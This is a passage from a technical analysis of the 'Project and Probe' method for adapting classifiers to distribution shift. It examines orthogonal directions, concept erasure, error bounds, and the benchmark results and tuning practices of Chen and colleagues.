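When the shortcut carries no information, adding one part of the first direction to four parts of the second cancels x1 exactly and leaves only x2. This combination is only 0.2 points more accurate than the second direction alone, and a probe fitted to a handful of labels could easily lose more than that by getting the weights slightly wrong. The gain is much larger on the reversed target. The best single direction there is the first one with its sign flipped, which is 91.0% accurate. The best combination uses both the reversed shortcut and the robust feature and is 98.7% accurate.

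### Discriminant analysis and principal components

Linear discriminant analysis finds the direction that best separates two classes relative to the spread within each class. If both classes are normally distributed with means μ1 and μ2 and the same covariance matrix Σ, that direction is proportional to Σ⁻¹(μ2 − μ1). Chen and colleagues proved that the first direction in Project and Probe is the same in this Gaussian model. In the two-feature example, the formula gives (8, 2), the same weights as Bayes' rule.

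With two classes, linear discriminant analysis gives only this one direction. *An Optimal Set of Discriminant Vectors* (Foley and Sammon, 1975) extended it to a series of directions, each separating the classes as well as possible while staying orthogonal to the earlier ones. In the Gaussian model, this series and the project stage give the same directions, because the lowest logistic loss along a direction depends only on how well it separates the classes. On the measure used earlier, the squared mean divided by the variance, (4, 1) scores 5 and (−1, 4) scores 0.55. The project stage is therefore close to Foley and Sammon's method, with the logistic loss in place of their criterion. The probe stage adds adaptation to a new distribution.

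Principal component analysis also produces an ordered series of orthogonal directions, but it ignores the labels. Its first direction is the one along which the data vary most, and each later direction has the most variance among those orthogonal to all the earlier ones. In the example's source data, x1 has a variance of 1.25 and x2 a variance of 2. The first principal component is about (0.57, 0.82), which puts more weight on the robust feature and is 82.8% accurate on the target.

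That beats the 67.3% of the first predictive direction, but only because the robust feature happens to be noisier. If we added a third coordinate of pure noise with a variance of 4, that coordinate would become the first principal component and predict nothing, whereas the first predictive direction would give it no weight. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, replacing the project stage with principal components lowered accuracy on both Waterbirds and CelebA. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (Yoo and Skapars, 2026) also reports that the variance of a language model's principal components did not predict how useful they were for transfer.

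### Using all the directions

When d equals D, the directions span the whole embedding and the projection discards nothing. If each direction has length 1, replacing z with Πz only rotates the embedding, possibly with a reflection. A probe with weights v on the rotated embedding gives the score

v·(Πz) = (Πᵀv)·z,

which is the score of an ordinary probe with weights Πᵀv. The two weight vectors also have the same length, so an ℓ2 penalty treats them equally. A probe fitted with such a penalty makes exactly the same predictions with or without the rotation, and so does one trained by gradient descent from zero. Orthogonality by itself therefore gives such a probe no advantage. Any gain has to come from putting the useful directions first and cutting off the rest.

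The two-feature example has d = D = 2, so its best combinations are no better than the best linear classifiers on x1 and x2. A gain becomes possible if we add 1,022 coordinates of independent noise that carry no information about the label. With unlimited source data, the first two directions are still (4, 1) and (−1, 4), with zeros in all the new coordinates. A third direction would add nothing predictive, so keeping d = 2 preserves everything the embedding contains about the label, and the target probe has two weights to set instead of 1,024. Two orthogonal directions picked at random would almost certainly miss most of both features.

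Chen and colleagues observed this ordering on Waterbirds. They used target data to fit two directions as stand-ins for the features, one on images where bird and background match and the other on images where they do not. They then measured how much of each direction lay outside the span of the first k learned directions. The early learned directions were closer to the shortcut than to the robust feature, but both features appeared at small k. A random orthogonal basis needed more directions to capture them. At k = 1,024, both lay entirely within the span.

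One exception to the argument about rotation is the published code, which does not scale the directions to length 1. With d = D, its output is a rotation followed by a stretch, so the lengths still depend on the source data. In the two-feature example, the first direction has length 8.2 and the second 1.5 at the lowest source loss. The probe would need a weight 5.4 times as large to give the second direction the same influence, and an ℓ2 penalty on that weight would be about 29 times as large. With few target labels, this penalty favours the first direction, which is mostly the shortcut.

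An ℓ1 penalty, unlike an ℓ2 penalty, depends on the choice of coordinates. Ng showed in *Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance* that logistic regression with an ℓ1 penalty needs a number of training examples that grows only logarithmically with the number of irrelevant features. An ℓ1-penalised probe could therefore benefit from the rotation even with d = D, if the rotation turned a useful predictor spread over hundreds of coordinates into a single coordinate.

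Adaptive optimisers are another exception, and Chen and colleagues trained all their models with AdamW. *How do simple rotations affect the implicit bias of Adam?* (2025) explains that rotating a feedforward network's input data also rotates its parameters, and that adaptive methods are sensitive to this. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026) reports a test in which a change of basis altered Adam's parameters by up to 91% of their size within 40 steps, even after the researchers undid the rotation. Plain gradient descent was unaffected apart from rounding error. Over twelve test problems, however, the rotations did not make Adam's final results systematically better or worse. These rotations did not depend on labels, whereas the basis learned in the project stage does, so the test does not rule out that the change of basis helps or harms Project and Probe.

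Truncation requires choosing d. A value that is too small can cut off the robust feature, as d = 1 does in the two-feature example, and one that is too large gives the probe more weights than a few labels can determine. Chen and colleagues tried d = 1, 4, 16, 64, 256 and 1,024 and chose among them using a separate set of labelled target data. In practice, those labels would be needed in addition to the M used for training.

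## What orthogonal weight vectors do and do not guarantee

Chen and colleagues argue that the orthogonality constraint ensures that each projected dimension carries "unique information not present in others", but the constraint guarantees something weaker. Orthogonal directions are linearly independent, so none is a weighted sum of the others, and d of them span a d-dimensional subspace. The scores along them can still be strongly correlated. How strongly depends on the scale at which the embedding holds each feature.

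### Doubling the shortcut feature

Suppose the network in the two-feature example doubled the shortcut feature, so that the embedding is (2·x1, x2) instead of (x1, x2). The two embeddings contain the same information, because halving the first coordinate recovers the original. In the rescaled embedding, the noise has a standard deviation of 1 in both coordinates, and the class means are (2, 1) and (−2, −1).

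The first direction becomes (2, 1). Its score is 2·(2·x1) + x2 = 4·x1 + x2, the same as before. The second direction becomes (−1, 2), and its score is −2·x1 + 2·x2. On source data, the label cancels out of this score and leaves only noise, so accuracy falls from 77.2% to 50%. On target data, where x1 no longer contains the label, the score is 81.4% accurate.

Other scales give other second directions:

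| Factor on x1 | Score along the second direction | Source accuracy | Target accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | −x1 + 16·x2 | 82.6% | 84.1% |
| 1 | −x1 + 4·x2 | 77.2% | 83.9% |
| 2 | −x1 + x2 | 50.0% | 81.4% |
| 4 | 4·x1 − x2 | 91.0% | 32.7% |

At a factor of 2, the source labels don't determine the sign, and the opposite sign would give 18.6% accuracy on the target. At a factor of 4, both directions rely mainly on the shortcut, and the second gives the robust feature a negative weight, so it is less accurate than guessing on the target.

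The best combination of the two directions is the same at every scale, but the scale matters if the projection discards some directions or the probe's training penalises large weights.

Rescaling is also a routine part of preparing data. Yoo and Skapars, for example, rescaled every coordinate of a language model's activations to unit variance before fitting their probes. In the two-feature example, the same rescaling would lower the second direction's source accuracy from 77.2% to 72.2%.

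The same problem arises with any invertible linear map. If we multiply every embedding by an invertible matrix A and the next layer's weights by A⁻¹, the network's predictions stay the same. *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (Cain, 2026) did this to a small network trained on handwritten digits, and the cosine similarity between pairs of hidden vectors changed by 0.13 on average while the predictions did not change. A probe with weights w needs the weights (A⁻¹)ᵀw to give the same scores on the new embeddings, so two orthogonal probes usually stop being orthogonal. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues more generally that cosines are evidence about features only relative to a chosen way of measuring angles.

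A pretrained network comes with one particular set of coordinates, and their scales may partly reflect how much pretraining relied on each feature. But pretraining had nothing to do with the new task, so there is no reason to expect those scales to separate the new task's shortcut from its robust feature.

### Equal noise in every direction

The factor of 2 is a special case because it makes the noise equal in both coordinates. More generally, suppose the class means are μ and −μ and the noise is normal with the same variance in every direction. The best predictor is proportional to μ. Any direction v orthogonal to μ has v·μ = 0, so its score has the same distribution in both classes. In a 1,024-dimensional embedding, every direction orthogonal to μ would be exactly 50% accurate on source data.

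The formula for Foley and Sammon's second direction breaks down in this case. Liu, Cai and Niranjan (2023), in *GO-LDA*, give it as proportional to

S⁻¹s − k·S⁻²s, with k = (sᵀS⁻²s)/(sᵀS⁻³s),

where s is the difference between the class means and S measures the spread within the classes. For the unscaled example this gives (−1, 4). When the noise is equal in all directions, S is a multiple of the identity matrix, the two terms cancel and the result is the zero vector. With a finite source dataset, the project stage would still return a second direction, but it would reflect chance patterns in the sample.

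The robust feature can still be recoverable, as the 81.4% target accuracy shows, but the source labels don't help find it among the other 1,022 dimensions. Real embeddings are less extreme. On Waterbirds, Chen and colleagues' early directions captured both bird and background sooner than a random basis did. Still, source labels can be a poor guide to which directions transfer. When Yoo and Skapars kept only the principal components that a source-trained deception probe weighted most heavily, a new probe using those components transferred about as well as one using the full embedding.

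### Why a useful second direction must overlap with the first

The overlap between predictors follows from a short derivation, which doesn't depend on the angle between their weights. Let w and b minimise the average squared error (y − w·x − b)², where x is the embedding. At the minimum, the remaining error is uncorrelated with every coordinate of x, since otherwise a small change to w would reduce it. It is therefore also uncorrelated with the score v·x along any direction v, so that

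Cov(v·x, w·x) = Cov(v·x, y).

If the scores along v are uncorrelated with those along w, the left side is zero, and v·x has no linear relation to the label. Any other direction that is linearly predictive must therefore give outputs correlated with the first predictor's. Dividing by the standard deviations gives the size of the overlap:

corr(v·x, w·x) = corr(v·x, y) / corr(w·x, y).

The denominator is at most 1, so the second score correlates with the first at least as strongly as it does with the label. In the unscaled example, the correlation with the label is 0.91 for the score along (4, 1) and 0.60 for the score along (−1, 4). The two scores therefore have a correlation of 0.65 with each other, although their weight vectors are orthogonal. When the shortcut is doubled, the second score has zero correlation with both the first score and the source label.

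Project and Probe uses the logistic loss. In the Gaussian model this makes no difference, because both losses lead to proportional weights. For other data, let p be the probability of the label +1 that the best logistic classifier assigns to an example, and let t be 1 for that label and 0 for the other. Setting the gradient to zero gives

Cov(v·x, p) = Cov(v·x, t),

so the result still holds, with the predicted probability in place of the score. An ℓ2 penalty (λ/2)·|w|² adds a term λ·(v·w) to the left side, which vanishes if v and w are orthogonal. The equation is only approximate when training stops early, as it does in Chen and colleagues' code. The first direction may then leave some of the linear signal unused, and a second direction could pick it up with less overlap.

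*LEACE* (2023), a paper on removing information from embeddings, proves that no linear predictor can beat a constant guess under any convex loss if and only if every coordinate has zero covariance with the label. This is equivalent to all classes having the same mean. The proof relies on the fact that replacing each example with its class mean can only lower a linear predictor's average loss. If the means are equal, the classes are then indistinguishable.

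This result concerns average loss, and a score that does not reduce average loss can still classify well. Suppose every landbird scores 0, while 90% of waterbirds score 1 and the other 10% score −9. Both classes have a mean of 0, so a logistic model of this score has no lower average loss than a constant prediction. But if the classes are the same size, a threshold of 0.5 classifies 95% of the birds correctly. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes the same limitation for AUROC, the probability that a random example of one class scores higher than a random example of the other. Nonlinear information can also remain, for instance if one class's scores are more spread out.

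### Evidence from concept erasure

Concept erasure, unlike Project and Probe, tries to remove a property, such as gender, from an embedding so that no classifier can predict it. One erasure method, iterative nullspace projection, still uses almost the same loop. In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) trained a linear classifier to predict the property, removed the component of every embedding along the classifier's weight vector, and repeated both steps on what remained. They proved that the successive weight vectors are orthogonal if the loss is convex and each classifier's weights start at zero.

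They tested it on word vectors, which represent each word by a list of numbers, using the 7,500 most male-biased and 7,500 most female-biased words. A linear classifier could at first separate the two groups perfectly. Its accuracy was still 54.4% after ten rounds and fell to 49.3% after 35. They used 300 classifiers to remove gender from the language model BERT's embeddings of short biographies. They concluded that dozens to hundreds of orthogonal directions span the "gender subspace".

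Nullspace projection needed 14 rounds to remove gender, bringing a linear classifier down to 50.5% accuracy. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) brought it down to 50.6% in one step, by removing the component along the difference between the two class means. One step would not have been enough if orthogonal directions carried separate information.

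In the two-feature example, the trained probe's weights are (4, 1), but the difference between the class means points along (1, 1). Removing the component along (4, 1) leaves a score that still predicts the label with 77.2% accuracy, while removing the one along (1, 1) leaves only multiples of x1 − x2, in which the label cancels out. *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (2022) proves that, for linear regression, the best projection for erasing a property also removes a single direction, the covariance between the embedding and the label.

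The later rounds of nullspace projection seem to remove mostly unrelated material. In Ravfogel and colleagues' experiment, 35 rounds raised the agreement between the word vectors and human judgements of word similarity from 0.373 to 0.489. Haghighatkhah and colleagues reached nearly the same score, 0.478 on average, by following their single projection with 34 random ones.

*LEACE* also needs only one step for a two-valued property, and its formula leads back to the derivation above. With x measured from its mean and c the covariance between x and the label, the formula reduces to

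r(x) = x − c·(w·x)/(w·c),

where w is again the least-squares predictor. This subtracts from every score v·x the part that a linear formula could predict from the first predictor's score. Nothing linearly predictive is left afterwards, so a second direction's linear information about the source label was all in the part it shared with the first.

The projection is oblique, meaning it moves points along c instead of at right angles to the remaining space. After it was used to remove gender from BERT's embeddings of biographies, linear classifiers could do no better than guessing the gender, while accuracy at predicting the person's profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. Erasing 18 part-of-speech categories removed 17 dimensions, whereas twenty rounds of nullspace projection removed 360 and still left some of the information readable.

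But linear methods do not remove nonlinear information. A small neural network could still identify gender in the word vectors with 85.0% accuracy after 35 rounds of nullspace projection, and with 81.6% after Haghighatkhah and colleagues' single projection. Project and Probe could not use such information because its target classifier is linear.

### Whitening the embedding first

Whitening is a linear change of coordinates that makes the embedding's coordinates uncorrelated, each with unit variance. Two scores are then uncorrelated exactly when their weight vectors are orthogonal. Rescaling the original embedding no longer changes the set of scores.

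But whitening also makes every later direction useless for predicting the source label. After whitening, orthogonal weights give uncorrelated outputs, so by the least-squares result, no linear signal remains outside the first direction. In the two-feature example, the second direction after whitening gives the score x2 − x1, the same as when the shortcut is doubled.

Discriminant analysis has used both constraints for decades. *On the Spectral Structure and Objective Equivalence of Orthogonal Multilabel Fisher Discriminants* (2026) contrasts methods that require orthogonal weights, such as Foley and Sammon's, with "uncorrelated" discriminant analysis, which requires uncorrelated outputs. Because Foley and Sammon's method allows correlated outputs, it can find as many directions as the embedding has dimensions, while the classical two-class method finds only one.

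### Subtracting one classifier from another

Uncorrelated outputs may be the wrong requirement in any case. The shortcut x1 and the robust feature x2 are independent among examples with the same label, but they have a correlation of 0.63 across the source data because both predict the label.

Xu, He and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Directions Orthogonal to a Classifier*, build their definition on this. They call two variables orthogonal if they are independent given the label and together determine the input. Given a "principal" classifier that uses only one of the variables and a "full" classifier that uses everything, they construct a classifier for the other variable. Its probability for class i is proportional to

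P(class i) × (full probability of i) / (principal probability of i).

With two equally common classes, this means subtracting the principal classifier's log-odds from the full classifier's. In the two-feature example, the full log-odds are 8·x1 + 2·x2. If the principal classifier uses only the shortcut, its log-odds are 8·x1, and subtracting them leaves 2·x2, the robust feature's contribution. The result does not depend on the embedding's scale because the method uses only predictions.

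A principal classifier that uses only the shortcut is hard to obtain. Training on source data produces the full classifier, and subtracting that from itself gives a probability of 1/2 for every input. Xu and colleagues therefore used extra information, either training the principal classifier on data in which only one variable differed between the classes or comparing several environments in which only that variable's relation to the label stayed the same. They also warn that simplicity bias may keep the full classifier from using all the features.

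In one of their applications, image translation, a network had to change a digit's colour without changing its background. A standard method preserved the background colour in 14.3% of images. Their orthogonal classifier raised this to 100% when the principal classifier came from the special data, and to between 91.1% and 98.0% when it came from several environments. When the task was to change gender but not hair colour in photographs of faces, the standard method preserved hair colour in 16.8% of cases and theirs in at most 57.4%.

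Another approach is to train the network itself to keep features apart. Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, divided the embedding into one part that predicted the diagnosis and another that predicted the shortcut, such as the patient's sex. They penalised statistical dependence between the two parts. Two of their penalties, distance correlation and mutual information, are zero only if the parts are independent. A third, maximum mean discrepancy, is zero whenever the parts have the same distribution, so it can be zero even when one part is a copy of the other.

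All three penalties require a shortcut label for every training image. The best results came from combining separation with rebalanced data. One likely reason is that rebalancing removes the correlation between diagnosis and shortcut in the training data. While the two are correlated, two parts that predict them accurately cannot be independent.

### Why overlapping predictors can still help

Adaptation only requires two predictors to respond differently to the shift, so that a few target labels can identify the more accurate one; the predictors can still agree on source data. In the unscaled example, the scores along (4, 1) and (−1, 4) have a correlation of 0.65 on source data, 0.50 when the shortcut stops carrying information, and −0.50 when the shortcut is reversed. On the reversed target, the first predictor is 9.0% accurate and the second 89.3%, so even a handful of labels would usually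 distinguish them.

Ravfogel and colleagues' experiments provide some evidence that successive directions correspond to different cues. For the biographies, they listed the words closest to each gender direction. The first direction separated "he" and "his" from "she" and "her". A later one had "Mark", "Jon" and "Darren" on one side and "actress", "Zumba" and "Diana" on the other, and the next had "recipe" and "cookbooks" on its female side. A predictor based on names or topics could still work after pronouns are removed. However, they trained each classifier on people from one randomly chosen profession, so some of this variety may come from the changing data rather than orthogonality.

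Several orthogonal directions can still depend on shortcuts that fail together. Suppose the embedding in the two-feature example has a third coordinate that holds another shortcut. This shortcut is as accurate as x1 and has independent noise, but is four times as large. Both shortcuts stop predicting the label in the target. The first two directions are then 99.9% and 97.8% accurate on source data but only 63.1% and 64.1% accurate on the target, and no combination of the two exceeds 64.8%. Adding the third direction would raise the best possible target accuracy to 84.1%, even though it has no predictive value on source data once the first two are in use.

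## Adapting with few target labels: theory and measurements

Chen and colleagues derived a bound that describes the trade-off between keeping too few directions and too many, and tested Project and Probe on six datasets.

### A bound on the target error

Let w* be the weight vector with the lowest average loss on the target distribution, among all linear classifiers on the full embedding. Let P be the matrix that projects a vector onto the space spanned by the d learned directions. Chen and colleagues fit a probe within that space to M target labels, with a weight vector of length at most 1, and compare its average target loss with that of w*. With probability at least 1 − δ, the excess is at most, up to constant factors,

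|w* − P·w*| + (√d + B·√log(1/δ)) / √M,

where B is the largest possible loss on one example.

The first term is the bias, which is the length of the part of w* outside the learned directions. More target labels do not reduce it. It appears in the bound because the loss changes at most in proportion to the change in the weights, so projecting w* onto the learned directions raises the loss by at most a multiple of that length. The second term is the variance, which is the error from fitting the probe to a small sample, and √(d/M) is the part of it that depends on d.

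With M = 16 labels, √(d/M) is 8 for d = 1,024 and 0.5 for d = 4. The ratio of these values is more informative than the values themselves, which can't be read as predicted error rates because the bound omits constants and an error rate can't exceed 1. By this formula, a probe on all 1,024 coordinates needs 4,096 labels to reduce the variance term to the value a four-direction probe reaches with 16.

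Reducing d helps only if the remaining directions still contain most of w*, and random directions do not. On average, d random directions out of D leave a fraction 1 − d/D of the squared length of w* outside, so the bias is multiplied by √(1 − d/D). With 64 directions out of 1,024, the variance term falls to a quarter of its original size, but the bias is multiplied by 0.97 and nearly all of the target signal is lost. Halving the bias would take 768 random directions.

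In the two-feature example, we can calculate the bias exactly. The first learned direction is proportional to (4, 1), and w* is scaled to length 1:

| Target | Direction of w* | Part of w* outside the first learned direction |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut works as in the source | (4, 1) | 0 |
| Shortcut carries no information | (0, 1) | 0.97 |
| Shortcut reversed | (−4, 1) | 0.47 |

Reversing the shortcut lowers the source classifier's accuracy the most, to 9.0%. But the bias is only about half as large as when the shortcut carries no information, because the target probe can give the first direction a negative weight. The source classifier's accuracy on the target is therefore a poor predictor of how many directions the probe needs.

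### What the proofs establish about later directions

The bound holds for any set of directions, so the case for Project and Probe depends on how quickly the bias falls as it adds directions learned from source data. Chen and colleagues study this in a Gaussian model where source and target have the same class means but different covariance matrices. Their bound for the learned directions starts with the part of w* outside the span of all d directions, then replaces it with the part outside the first direction alone. This is valid because adding directions cannot enlarge the remainder. But the resulting bound is the same for d = 1 and d = 100, so it does not show that any direction after the first helps.

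The rate that improves with d, √(1 − d/D), applies to random projections. In the Gaussian model, the paper multiplies this rate by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between source and target, which measures how much the two distributions differ. The resulting formula cannot be right in general. If source and target are identical, the divergence is zero, so the formula implies that a single random direction has no bias. But by the paper's lemma on random projections, such a direction has a large bias even then. The error is in the last step of the proof, which bounds both the bias and the divergence from above by the same quantity and then wrongly concludes that the divergence bounds the bias.

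The √d in the variance term also needs a stronger assumption than the paper makes. The proof assumes that each coordinate of the embedding is at most some constant. A vector with D such coordinates can be as long as √D times that constant, and projection does not shorten it if it lies in the span of the learned directions. But the proof limits the projected length to about √d. The √d bound holds if the d scores themselves are bounded, or on average if the embeddings vary equally in every direction.

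If the length of the weights is limited and the embeddings all have length at most R, the same kind of argument gives a variance term of order R/√M for every d, including d = D. The number of coordinates then affects variance only through the length of the embeddings. A well-regularised probe on the full embedding may therefore need far fewer labels than √(D/M) suggests.

Another theorem, covering all the learned directions together, states that the project stage maximises a lower bound on the mutual information between the d scores and the label, and that this bound is within a constant of the true value. Mutual information measures how much the scores reduce uncertainty about the label. With two classes it cannot exceed one bit, so the guarantee is informative only if the constant is well below one bit, and the theorem gives no value for the constant.

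The theorem also assumes that the two classes differ little along every direction. Their Jensen–Shannon divergence, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 bit for distributions that do not overlap, must shrink in proportion to 1/d. A strong shortcut violates this assumption. In the two-feature example, the shortcut is 97.7% accurate, which implies a divergence of at least 0.84 bits. Chen and colleagues explain that they need the assumption because, if the classes differ strongly, the project stage may select two directions whose information about the label overlaps, when the best projection would keep only one.

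For the directions after the first, the theory therefore guarantees only that the bias never rises as d grows and that it reaches zero at d = D, which is true of any sequence of orthogonal directions. No stronger guarantee could hold for all data. When the noise is equal in every direction, the source labels give no information about which directions to choose after the first, so the later ones capture w* no faster than random directions would.

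A simulation by Chen and colleagues shows the trade-off in a 20-dimensional Gaussian model. Without a shift, one direction gave the best accuracy even with very few labels. Under a moderate shift, using fewer directions (smaller d) improved accuracy when labels were few but reduced it when there were many. Under the most severe shift, the part of w* outside the learned directions shrank slowly, so using all 20 directions was best and the project stage provided no useful reduction in dimension.

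### Accuracy on six datasets

For experiments on real images, Chen and colleagues used frozen embeddings from a large pretrained vision transformer. Besides Waterbirds, CelebA and the four-block collages of Teney and colleagues, they used three datasets in which the shift comes from how the images were collected or grouped. Camelyon17 contains tissue patches from several hospitals, with a new hospital as the target. Living17 has 17 animal classes, with different subtypes in source and target. FMoW contains satellite images of 62 kinds of building or land use, with Africa as the target.

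The experiments used 2 to 128 target images per class, or 1 to 5 on Living17 and FMoW, and averaged each result over ten runs. One baseline was ordinary linear probing on the target labels. Another projected the embedding onto random orthogonal directions before fitting the probe. A third was the method of Teney and colleagues, which trains many classifiers on source data and penalizes similarity between them.

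The results on Living17 and FMoW, as target accuracy in percent, were:

| Method | Living17, 1 per class | 2 | 5 | FMoW, 1 per class | 2 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random projection | 85.7 | 92.7 | 99.2 | 16.3 | 23.6 | 33.3 |
| Linear probing | 87.1 | 95.0 | 98.8 | 17.5 | 24.0 | 35.1 |
| Project and Probe | 91.2 | 95.7 | 99.2 | 20.2 | 28.7 | 37.2 |

On Living17, the lead over linear probing is 4.1 points with one image per class and almost disappears with two. On FMoW, the lead is between 2 and 5 points throughout. One image per class means 17 labels on Living17 and 62 on FMoW, compared with four in the smallest two-class experiments.

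For Waterbirds and CelebA, Chen and colleagues report the three targets separately: matching (the shortcut always agrees with the label), mismatched (it never does) and balanced (it carries no information). Each cell gives the accuracy of linear probing, then that of Project and Probe:

| Target | 2 per class | 8 per class | 32 per class | 128 per class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, matching | 88.3 / 97.9 | 92.3 / 98.0 | 94.6 / 98.2 | 97.3 / 98.2 |
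| Waterbirds, balanced | 82.4 / 94.1 | 86.8 / 94.2 | 90.4 / 94.1 | 94.0 / 94.4 |
| Waterbirds, mismatched | 83.2 / 91.0 | 91.5 / 91.2 | 94.9 / 94.5 | 96.8 / 96.9 |
| CelebA, matching | 94.5 / 97.8 | 96.8 / 98.1 | 97.1 / 97.9 | 97.9 / 98.8 |
| CelebA, balanced | 60.1 / 77.4 | 66.3 / 78.2 | 72.3 / 79.4 | 78.4 / 81.8 |
| CelebA, mismatched | 84.8 / 89.1 | 89.0 / 91.3 | 94.5 / 93.4 | 95.9 / 96.4 |

With two images per class, Project and Probe leads on every target by 3 to 17 points. The lead lasts longest on the balanced targets. On the mismatched targets, it disappears by 8 images per class on Waterbirds and by 32 on CelebA.

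The gains on the matching targets do not require adaptation. A classifier trained only on source data scores 97.6% on the matching Waterbirds target and 97.8% on the CelebA one, about the same as Project and Probe. Linear probing does worse there because it does not use the source labels and relearns the task from a few target images.

The mismatched targets are easier than they sound because the reversed shortcut still predicts every label. On CelebA with two images per class, Project and Probe is about 12 points more accurate on the mismatched target than on the balanced one. This fits the calculation for the two-feature example, where the reversed shortcut left less bias than an uninformative one. A high score on a mismatched target therefore does not show that the probe uses the robust feature.

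Project and Probe's gain came from using source labels to choose the directions, and reducing the dimension did little by itself. On the balanced Waterbirds target with two images per class, random projection reached 82.9%, half a point above linear probing and 11 points below Project and Probe. On the corresponding CelebA target, it was slightly worse than linear probing. Yoo and Skapars found something similar in language models, where 8 to 15 well-chosen principal components transferred far better on two of three targets than the same number of components with the highest variance.

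The best number of directions, d, depended on the shift. For the matching targets, where the shift is mild, d = 1 was best. Larger values were needed for the mismatched targets and for the collages in which only the clothing or the photograph predicted the label. Accuracy on these was highest with many directions and many target labels. When the shift is severe, the probe needs many directions but cannot fit their weights well from few labels.

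On Camelyon17 there was little to gain. The source classifier already reached 93.1% on the new hospital, and Project and Probe raised this to 93.5%. The collages left much more room:

| Block that predicts the label | Source classifier | Project and Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digit | 75.9% | 98.0% |
| Photograph | 71.8% | 90.9% |
| Item of clothing | 61.3% | 85.0% |

These collage results are the clearest sign that the method can reach features other than the dominant one, because the remaining blocks do not predict the label in the target. But Chen and colleagues do not state how many target labels they used for this comparison.

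They also compared four methods on the balanced targets. D-BAT and DivDis train several classifiers that must disagree on unlabelled target images, so they use data that Project and Probe does not need:

| Method | Waterbirds, 2 per class | 8 | 32 | CelebA, 2 per class | 8 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principal components | 81.5 | 85.4 | 90.7 | 61.4 | 65.6 | 75.2 |
| D-BAT | 90.1 | 91.5 | 92.3 | 76.7 | 78.4 | 78.5 |
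| DivDis | 89.5 | 91.1 | 93.0 | 76.2 | 77.8 | 77.7 |
| Project and Probe | 91.8 | 91.7 | 92.7 | 76.5 | 78.3 | 80.8 |

With few labels, principal components did about as badly as linear probing. Project and Probe roughly matched the two disagreement methods, and its largest lead was 2.3 points, on CelebA with 32 images per class. But its result for Waterbirds with two images per class is 91.8% here and 94.1% in the previous comparison, which is nominally the same experiment. This unexplained difference is larger than most of the gaps between the three best methods, so their order means little.

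### The labels used for tuning

The counts of 2 to 128 images per class cover only the images used to fit the target probe. Chen and colleagues also used a labelled target validation set to choose among 54 combinations of three learning rates, three regularisation strengths and six values of d. For linear probing, they tuned only the learning rate and regularisation strength, which gave nine combinations. They also used held-out target accuracy to decide when to stop training. They note that earlier researchers tuned their methods in the same way, and describe tuning without such data as an open problem.

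These extra labels can far outnumber the training labels. To tell 94% accuracy from 86%, a validation set needs roughly a hundred labelled images, 25 times as many as the four used for training in the smallest experiment. Anyone who has a few hundred labelled images could instead train on them. Linear probing with 128 images per class reached 94.0% on the balanced Waterbirds target and 78.4% on the CelebA one, while Project and Probe with two per class reached 94.1% and 77.4%. Linear probing also relied on the validation set for tuning, but the comparison suggests that much of the apparent saving in labels could disappear once the total includes validation labels.

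The results give another reason to suspect that tuning matters. On the balanced Waterbirds target, the source classifier scores 86.1%. Four target labels raise this to 94.1%, and the next 252 add only 0.3 points. Yet four labels are often too few to determine which feature to use. With two images of each class from the balanced target, there is a 1/16 chance that all four backgrounds match the birds and a 1/16 chance that none do. In one draw out of eight, therefore, the background classifies the labelled images as well as the bird does, either directly or in reverse.

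The source data and the settings chosen on the validation set probably determined most of the classifier before the four labels had much influence. If the four labels had decided how to weight the features, an occasional ambiguous draw should have produced a bad run. But the reported uncertainty over ten runs is 0.16 points, and even if that is the standard error of the average, individual runs differed by only about half a point. This is not proof, because there is a one in four chance that none of the ten draws was ambiguous.

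In the two-feature example, tuning can improve target accuracy even without a second direction. With the published settings, training stops with the first direction near (0.8, 0.7), which is 81% accurate on the target where the shortcut carries no information, compared with 67.3% after full training. If the tuning covered the project stage, choosing settings by accuracy on a target validation set would favour such an undertrained direction, and the gain would look like a benefit of Project and Probe.

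### Recovered features or lower variance

Project and Probe could improve on linear probing by finding the robust feature among its later directions and giving it more weight, or simply by keeping a good source classifier without fitting noise. The balanced targets and the collages can help distinguish these explanations, because the shortcut is uncorrelated with the label in those datasets.

On the balanced targets, Project and Probe beats both linear probing and the source classifier. Lower variance explains the lead over linear probing but not the lead over the source classifier, which uses no target labels and so has no variance from them. Project and Probe's final classifier is also better suited to the target, possibly because a later direction contains more of the robust feature or because the first direction was undertrained.

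A third candidate is the classifier's offset. In the source data, 15% of the CelebA images show blond people and 23% of the Waterbirds images show waterbirds, while both figures are 50% in the balanced targets. A source classifier therefore predicts "not blond" and "landbird" too readily. Refitting the offset on a few class-balanced images corrects this without changing the classifier's direction. For CelebA, the correction is about 1.7 in log-odds, which could account for part of the rise from 59.9% for the source classifier to 77.4% with two images per class.

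Chen and colleagues' evidence that the early directions capture both background and bird is also hard to interpret, because they represented the bird with a direction fitted to mismatched images. In those images the reversed background predicts the label perfectly, so the direction can be partly background. In the two-feature example, fitting a classifier to the reversed target gives (−4, 1), which is mostly the reversed shortcut. The first learned direction captures much of that vector but very little of the robust feature. A direction fitted to the balanced target would have represented the bird better.

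When they removed the orthogonality constraint, the method was good enough under some mild shifts but often failed under severe ones, where it tended to learn only the shortcut. We would expect this, because without the constraint all d directions converge to the same one with enough training, and the probe effectively has d = 1. The experiment therefore shows that having several different directions can help, but not that directions learned from source labels under an orthogonality constraint are better than other different directions.

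A more informative ablation would keep the first learned direction and replace the others with random directions orthogonal to it. The probe would have the same number of weights, and so about the same variance, but the later directions would no longer depend on the source labels. In the two-feature example with 1,022 added noise coordinates, the best probe on two such directions would stay near 67% on the target where the shortcut carries no information, while Project and Probe could reach 84.1%. If the two versions scored about the same on real data, the later learned directions would contain little recovered information.

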